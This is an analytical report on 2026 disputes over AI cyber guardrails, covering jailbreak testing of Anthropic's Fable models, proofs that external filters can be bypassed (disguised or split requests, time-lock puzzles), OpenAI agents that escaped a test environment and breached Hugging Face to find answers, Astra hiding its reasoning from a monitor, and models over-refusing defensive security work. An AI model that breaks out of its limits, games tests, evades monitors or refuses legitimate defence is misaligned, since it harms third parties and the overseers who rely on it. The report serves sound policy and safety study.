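Anthropic also cited the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company had an interest in reporting this, and it did not describe the tests. If this account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and praised the safeguards that were in place when the commerce secretary issued the export order.

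### Looser filters from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

When it relaunched Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for people to report cyber jailbreaks they find in the model. The programme runs on HackerOne, a website through which companies receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic also set up a team to watch the most important reporting channels around the clock.

A further layer of monitoring had been running since June. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation immediately after it responds, noting whether the user seems to want something harmful and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Because the comparison was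 with another AI system, the method could score well and still miss the same misuse as that system. It uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed but, like log review, it works only after the answer has been sent.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Without cyber filters, it wrote a working exploit in 98% of the Firefox trials, up from 88.4%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic still narrowed what the filters block. Fable 5.1 lets any user search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It continues to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software is distributed, because attackers usually don't have access to the source code.

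With this change, Anthropic comes close to conceding Moussouris's point. In June the government restricted Fable 5 after the model identified flaws in source code, and less than three months later Anthropic let everyone use a more capable model to do the same. The distinction between source code and compiled programs should help many defenders. It offers less protection to open-source software, because attackers can read its code as easily as anyone else.

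Anthropic kept a wide safety margin around what it still blocked because the model was more skilled. Even so, Fable 5.1 interrupted far less defensive coding than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with lighter filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported new protections for business customers. Anthropic considers these equivalent to keeping none of the customers' data, but they still allow it to police misuse.

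Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 and found neither a universal jailbreak nor a way to get a complete exploit from that model alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model had only found and patched a flaw, which the rules permit. In the other ten, the testers divided the work into requests that each looked acceptable, as GTG-1002 had done with Claude Code. Four of those attempts produced a working exploit, but a less capable model supplied the decisive steps each time. Anthropic expects that the weaker models could have done about as well unaided, but it does not report testing this. If they needed Fable 5.1's help, its filter missed an attack split between two models.

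In other tests, 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions. On 24 files with known flaws, it got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which the new rules allow, but it did not get any working exploits. Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5 to Anthropic's own automated attacker.

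Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This is a weaker claim than its June statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find and use might therefore not be rated critical.

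Anthropic loosened the filters again in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for exploit writing and penetration testing and hands them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

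A fall in the number of blocks doesn't by itself confirm Anthropic's claim, since a filter that misses more attacks also blocks less. But if Anthropic is right and the two versions received similar requests, about three in five of the cyber blocks on Fable 5.1 added nothing to its robustness, even though Anthropic had already reduced the false positives once.

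## The White House demand for guardrails that cannot be bypassed

On 17 June 2026, five days after the export controls took Fable 5 offline, WIRED reported that the government would allow its return only if nobody could circumvent the guardrails. In *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, Myle described this as a demand for zero jailbreaks. Two weeks later the government lifted the controls, although Anthropic had not met that condition and doubted that anyone could.

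### What officials wanted

The administration had started with a smaller request. On 13 June David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the reported bypass or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said Amodei refused, and that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the bypass. A company can patch a technique it knows about, but the demand WIRED reported also covered techniques nobody had found yet.

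Officials were mainly worried about the model behind the guardrails. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is bound to be serious. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, Dawn reported. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), another official said the order covered only Anthropic because other companies' models fell short of the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at or above that bar would have to go through the administration.

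If only the guardrails keep the public from Mythos, a way around them matters even when the first person to use it gains nothing of value. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, compares this argument to worrying about a bear that has left its cage and eaten only two flowers, but denies that the bear ever got out. The post proposes applying the technique to real, unpatched code that only a Mythos-class model had managed to exploit, to see whether Fable 5 does better than its rivals. Anthropic's published comparison was not such a test.

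Some complaints were about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials also objected that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government had set up a planned clearinghouse for new models, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. Better communication might have resolved this dispute, but unbreakable guardrails would not have.

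### The experts' answer

On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspected no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It added that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has similarly warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material a model reads.

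More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could find the same flaws and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). The letter came out before WIRED's report, so the signers were responding to the order, not to the demand for guardrails that cannot be bypassed.

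Fable 5 had failed a zero-jailbreak standard before it went on sale, because UK AISI had needed only hours to get it to answer single questions about exploiting flaws. Since at least 2023, computer scientists had been working on the harder question of whether any guardrails could meet that standard.

### The argument that no guarantee is possible

The guarantee the officials want would have to ensure that no series of requests, from anyone, could ever get help with an attack from a model that can still hack and is still useful to programmers. The case against such a guarantee rests on three premises: attackers can disguise harmful material, they can split it into harmless parts, and a filter has less computing power than the model it guards.

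*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the premise about disguise. Suppose a filter allows some answers and forbids others, and the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies. For any forbidden text *x* and allowed text *y*, some reversible code turns *x* into *y*, and a user who knows the code can turn *y* back into *x*. If the filter can't tell which codes the user knows, it has to forbid *y* too, and every other allowed text for the same reason. The filter must therefore forbid everything or allow everything.

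The proof needs no cryptography, but it assumes that the model carries out such instructions without mistakes and that the filter sees only the answer. A filter that also reads the request might notice the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues respond with Rice's theorem, the result that no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program does. If the request contains a program, the filter may have to run it to find out what it does. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but people who write malware detectors face a practical form of the same difficulty on real ones.

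An attacker can also avoid requesting anything forbidden by collecting harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembling them afterwards, much as GTG-1002's operators did. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Even a filter that permits only two different answers lets one bit of information through per conversation, and enough bits can encode any text. But the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, and someone who knows that may not need much help. The argument is also weaker when the provider links conversations and accounts.

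The premise about computing power comes from economics. A filter has to check every request, so providers want it to be much cheaper to run than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this gap can be enough to defeat it. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message quickly but takes a set amount of computation to open. In the version they use, the key to the message comes from

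*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large secret primes, *r* is a random number and *t* sets the delay. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to perform *t* squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With *t* at a billion and *n* at a typical size, opening the puzzle takes a billion squarings, while making it takes a few thousand multiplications.

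In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides it in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and then carries out the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message and that the filter can't inspect the model's internal workings.

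Ball and colleagues prove related results under other assumptions:

| What the filter checks | Filters that fail | What the model does | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Opens the puzzle and obeys | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | All efficient filters | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist (no assumption for a single prompt) |
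| Prompts | All efficient filters | Publishes a key and keeps the matching secret one | Public-key encryption exists |
| Answers | All efficient filters, even ones that run longer than the model | Hides harm that nobody can efficiently recognise | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Nobody has published a refutation of these widely used conjectures either. The puzzle based on secret primes is the most vulnerable, because a large quantum computer could break it. Other researchers have since built time-lock puzzles from a version of Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers, so the argument against the filters would still hold if someone broke the older puzzle. The single-prompt case doesn't depend on any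 of these conjectures, because it uses a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that nobody ever reuses.

### What the theorems leave open

Ball and colleagues prove that there are models a weaker, external filter can't protect, but they don't prove this for every model. They acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. A bypass is easy there because that model already has what it needs to open the puzzle. An attacker facing Fable 5 would have to find a disguise that the model understands and the filters miss. The theorems provide no way to find one and no estimate of how long the search would take.

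Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by citing a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed purely theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. That is a good reason not to dismiss theoretical weaknesses, but the testers' results are better evidence of how much effort it takes to bypass Fable 5's guardrails.

Both papers also leave out probes, an important guardrail that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Probes read a model's internal activity, where a disguised request may become recognisable once the model has interpreted it. Glukhov and colleagues exclude such methods from their proofs, though they expect it would be hard to guarantee that the methods are reliable. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model's internals can't make it safe, which is, if anything, an argument for probes. The theorems therefore don't rule out a version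 of Fable 5 whose guardrails can't be bypassed. But officials were asking for a guarantee that nobody knew how to give, and no number of failed attacks could have shown that the guarantee held.

### Three ways to keep the demand, and their costs

A developer could try to get around this argument by using a filter as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues object that someone would then have to make the filter safe, and that a provider who could do that might as well offer the filter to users and drop the original model. The objection is weaker for Fable 5, because Anthropic's main worry is misuse by customers, and a second copy of the model might judge requests well. But running a second copy could roughly double the computing needed for each request, and a disguised request that fools one copy may also fool the other. A harmful task split across several requests could still get through.

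Blocking the whole subject of security would remove the need for fine judgements. In Glukhov and colleagues' strictest version, users can send only pre-approved requests and receive pre-approved answers, which turns the model into a large lookup table. Even then, checking every combination of answers could take an unreasonable amount of work. A looser ban on security topics would not have stopped the Amazon researchers, who got their results through ordinary code repair. The ban would have to cover debugging too, and programmers would lose much of what they pay for. Defenders would suffer most because, as Moussouris points out, the flaws remain in the software even if guardrails make them harder to find.

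Withholding the model is the only one of these options that reliably keeps the public from misusing it, and it is what the government chose. The blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which Amodei told Lutnick that the order meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." But outsiders can sometimes get access even to a restricted model. Tom's Hardware reports that in April some had reached Mythos without permission by using information from a data breach.

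Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that the suspension also did harm by teaching customers, especially in Europe, not to rely on American models for anything essential. More American businesses also began to discuss open-source models. The most capable of these are Chinese, and anyone who downloads one can remove its guardrails. Kahn saw no sign that any of them could yet chain flaws into complete attacks as Mythos does, but thought one probably would within months. Withholding Fable 5 for longer might therefore have added little protection while pushing customers towards models with weaker guardrails.

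### The terms the government accepted

The government quickly moved towards a compromise. By 18 June, a day after WIRED's report, the White House and Anthropic were drafting a joint framework for assessing risks, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use it. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 has fewer guardrails than Fable 5, so the government was relying largely on who the users were. Glukhov and colleagues recommended a similar approach in 2023, urging developers to treat harmful output as a security problem and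 borrow methods such as access controls and user monitoring.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his reason, an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means goods end up with people who aren't supposed to have them. An official can judge that risk acceptable without believing it is zero.

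In return, Anthropic agreed to search for and address security risks, alert the government to malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their guardrails, so the government could test both before broad release. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The only guardrail change it announced for Fable 5 was the classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. In the same announcement, it predicted that people would find more jailbreaks, including some narrow harmful ones.

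In effect, the government accepted a repair that blocked the known bypass almost every time, plus continued monitoring, reporting and advance testing. These terms were close to what Sacks had asked for on 13 June, with more supervision. Lutnick could therefore say in a September interview, reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), "They've done what we asked." But the terms fell well short of the demand that WIRED had reported. Some outlets attributed the government's softer position to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, though officials did not give those reasons.

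Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks would make it explicit that imperfect guardrails can be tolerated. Besides capability gain, it scores how many kinds of attack a jailbreak unblocks, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. The last two scores cover practical questions that the impossibility theorems don't answer, namely how hard a jailbreak is to use and to find. Anthropic began drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and hoped it would become the basis for industry-wide rules.

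The government had not published a threshold of its own. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department what principled distinctions, if any, it was drawing among advanced models (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Senators were still asking for a public and durable framework in August (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The Fable 5 settlement showed developers that the government would tolerate some jailbreaks, but they could not know in advance which one would take a model offline.

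## OpenAI from the Hugging Face breach to GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over Fable 5 was about people who might misuse a model. Within two weeks of Fable 5's return in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to. Hugging Face runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had weakened its models' refusals and left out its classifiers to measure how well the models could hack. Less than two months later, it released GPT-6 Astra, which was better at hacking than the OpenAI model it replaced. The new model had more guardrails, and vetted defenders got separate access.

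### From a test environment into Hugging Face

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they are given a known software flaw and must write a working exploit for it. OpenAI ran many copies as agents, which could use tools and work alone for long periods. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unnamed research model that it never intended to release. The company had trained this model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, played a smaller part.

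ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Some of those 198 may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and many began looking for the answers elsewhere. Their test environment had no direct internet access, but it had a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service, used them to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions. They also used the service as a message board to exchange passwords and techniques. About 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved.

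Between 10 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in its systems and using login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They got from a single worker to administrator access on several clusters in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the attack. In late May an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July OpenAI shut down the package service, which the agents had overloaded, and found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI resumed the tests two days later. Hugging Face detected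 the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until 20 July.

Most of these details come from OpenAI, but they are unflattering to the company, and it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate the main findings. Hugging Face's independent account matches OpenAI's on the main points.

### An attack that nobody requested

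The breach showed that refusals had left the models' ability to hack intact. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example because OpenAI sells the same model with guardrails. During the incident, one GPT-5.6 agent reproduced another agent's attack and ran its own code on a Hugging Face production worker. Others copied data from private datasets. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) describes the models as having "reduced cyber refusals", and nothing in its account suggests that the company had taught GPT-5.6 Sol new hacking skills for the test. OpenAI did let some agents reason for far longer than its public products do, so the commercial version might have done somewhat worse even without guardrails.

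Better refusals would not necessarily have prevented the attack. Refusals are meant to stop harmful requests, but OpenAI's staff had given the agents a legitimate exercise. The agents attacked Hugging Face because its servers might hold the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, getting a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by breaking out of their assigned limits. This kind of probing became more common as training went on.

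OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its public products would have caught the attack. It says its classifiers would have flagged the exploit-writing tasks as unsafe. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in Codex, its coding product, attempts to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of their earlier rate. OpenAI also tested auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission. It ran auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run checked.

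OpenAI ran these tests itself, after the fact, and calls the last two preliminary. The classifier result is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the classifiers would have blocked the assigned exercise rather than recognised the escape. In May, an agent working on a spreadsheet could not open some linked files, so it tried to break into the package service. A filter for hacking requests would not flag a spreadsheet task. Auto-review is more relevant because it examines the agent's actions, whatever the user asked for.

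Other companies' models have the same problem. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that every model UK AISI tested sometimes cheated on the hacking tests by doing something out of scope or forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

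### Guardrails that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face's security team wanted an AI model to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

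Fortune (2026) observed that this part of the story attracted more attention than the break-in. Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that Anthropic made them. Hugging Face said the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. The guardrails delayed Hugging Face somewhat, but the delay would have been worse for a victim with no substitute ready.

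*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study by the company Scale AI, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It used the 2,390 prompts from the student competition mentioned earlier, each a single request with no follow-up. The students had used three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude.

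| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The 43.8%, sometimes reported as "nearly 44%", therefore applies only to the worst task, and it is probably too high. The researchers counted refusals with a program that flagged any response containing a phrase such as "potentially malicious", even if the model went on to help. Good advice on hardening a system might easily include those words. When three of the researchers read 200 responses themselves, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program counted 50%. The researchers call their rates upper bounds.

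Comparisons between types of prompt are more informative because the same counting errors affect both sides to some extent. Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the claims of permission and changed little else, the refusal rate on those prompts fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so developers may have taught the models to distrust such claims.

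The study is old for this field, and it measured refusals by the models themselves, not by the classifiers that now surround them. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates from leading models in August 2026. Two months earlier, Fable 5's filters had interrupted routine incident response. The Scale AI researchers add that refusals may do more damage as defenders automate their work, because a person can rephrase a refused question, while a defensive agent might leave a system exposed and report the job as done.

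### What OpenAI changed before releasing Astra

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its test environments better and expanded monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safety measures a model needs.

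On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later.

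OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the rating required protection against malicious users and against the model acting without authorisation. To address the second risk, OpenAI trained Astra to respect restrictions and added a monitor that reads the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works). The monitor can pause or end a task, but it runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it steps in. For some requests from customers' own software, it can raise an alert but cannot automatically stop the work.

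OpenAI also built a test based on the breach. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a decoy nearby, a poorly protected system that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoy in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the breach, but it may not carry over to other situations. On 28 September UK AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other systems rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

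When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the decoy and told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote less that would give the attack away, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every one. Astra's production monitor sees both the chain of thought and the actions, but these attacks were blatant, and a subtler one might be harder to recognise from the actions alone.

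### The limits on the public version

OpenAI gives people different levels of access to its models' hacking abilities depending on how much it trusts them. In August, before Astra was ready, it introduced two tiers for defenders under the name Daybreak.

| Access | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Default | Astra with all its guardrails |
| Accounts considered higher risk | Astra with a stricter refusal policy that covers most dual-use work |
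| Daybreak Blue | Fewer blocks on finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking repairs |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained to be better at specialised hacking tasks and to refuse less |

At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI did not name the companies. Daybreak Blue, another access tier, followed. On tests that simulate an authorised attack, Astra completed 7.4% of tasks by default and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate set of advanced cyber tasks.

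The best-known figure for the default version of Astra is that it refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so the comparison favors Astra. To check that Astra had not just learned to refuse attacks like those in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program it had not used to train the model. The test left out the classifiers, so the 8.5% of prompts that got through is not the failure rate of the finished product.

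Hacking was still Astra's weakest subject in this test. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the jailbreaks about biology and violence. A plausible reason for the gap is that hacking knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses.

OpenAI also tested the complete set of guardrails. Previously reported jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on its benchmark. OpenAI also ran automated searches for new jailbreaks, one part of which used about 200,000 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI's own attackers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, which outsiders can't. Four private testing companies, which had less inside information, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unblock forbidden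 work without making the model much worse at hacking.

Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that Astra's guardrails take more skill and effort to break than its predecessor's. They don't show how long a well-funded group would need. OpenAI's searches succeeded with privileged access, and a group without it could partly compensate by spending more time.

### The British test with safeguards off

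In December 2026 UK AISI published results for Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it and followed good security practice throughout. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no deliberate path for the attacker to discover, unlike most cyber ranges, so a model had to find its own way in.

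*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably above 78%.

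The conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes, gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended. A company with alert security staff might have noticed an intruder during those five hours. Other targets have also proved harder. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none of the seven in the top category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's system card.

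UK AISI had also disabled the cyber safeguards. In the formula for added harm given earlier, the test is therefore evidence about *h*, the harm an attacker can do with the model's help, but not about *p*, the chance of getting past the guardrails. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and Astra's successes suggest that *h* rose sharply within a few months. If so, guardrails that let through the same share of attempts as before would now allow more harm.

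The low cost also matters, because an attacker who got past the guardrails could afford to try many networks and give up on the well-defended ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The advice is sensible even for those that trust OpenAI's guardrails, because other developers may soon have models this capable.

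### Vetted access as an alternative

Blocking exploit work for everyone would leave many defenders where Hugging Face was in July, while allowing it for everyone would give attackers something close to the model UK AISI tested. Vetted access avoids this choice by judging the user as well as the request. The benefit is substantial when it works, since Astra with Daybreak Blue completed every task in OpenAI's test of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

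The extra help also makes a Daybreak Blue account worth stealing. Based on the earlier proof-of-concept figures, a thief with a trusted account would get about 38 times as many exploits as a default user, without needing a jailbreak. OpenAI lists stolen trusted accounts as a threat and requires individual members to use stronger login security. This should stop many password thieves, but it may do less against an intruder who already controls a trusted company's computers. People also handle credentials carelessly. In the Hugging Face breach, one agent found 14 working ones in a single public dataset.

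Vetting can also let in the wrong people. Suppose that 5,000 people apply, that 1% of them are attackers, and that the checks catch 90% of the attackers but wrongly reject 5% of everyone else. Five attackers would get in, and almost 250 honest defenders would be turned away. Stricter checks would admit fewer attackers but probably reject more defenders. These figures are hypothetical, and OpenAI does not appear to have published real ones. Monitoring users after admission is still important, because five attackers with a less restricted model could do more damage than a much larger group limited by the default guardrails.

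Checking users' identities does not stop a model from attacking without being asked. In August, Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. The model had also run without classifiers during the breach. Blue's users work under different conditions from OpenAI's test, but a trustworthy user could still start an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Even UK AISI has published an incident report about unsanctioned agent behaviour during its own cyber testing. Vetted users therefore need to isolate and monitor their agents, which may be difficult for small security teams.

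Small defenders may not get access. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations, but it is expanding the programme in phases and restricting access in places it considers high-risk, even though honest people there also have networks to protect. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, but someone who has never needed it is unlikely to apply before an attack. Even Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, got access only after the breach. A defender without access can run an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, if it has the hardware. Commenters on Hugging Face's disclosure disagreed about whether small companies could afford that.

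## Kimi K3: a downloadable model that assisted attacks

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach because anyone can download that model. On 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched a more capable model, Kimi K3, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined K3 in the meantime and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot published the weights on schedule, four days after the testers reported this.

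### What the joint evaluation measured

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations during the tests. The agencies give no refusal counts, so K3 may still have declined some requests. Most of their assessment covers how well K3 performed when it attempted the tasks.

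The first measure was ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and grades how far the model gets towards a working exploit. It grades 16 capabilities in all, according to the trade site TechInformed. The lowest grades only require the model to crash the browser or make it run the faulty code. For higher grades, the model has to read and change memory that should be off limits, then control what the program does next. The top grade is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like.

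The second measure was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model starts with access to the network and has to steal passwords, move between machines, tamper with the system that builds the company's software and finally take data out. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

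| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the range, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

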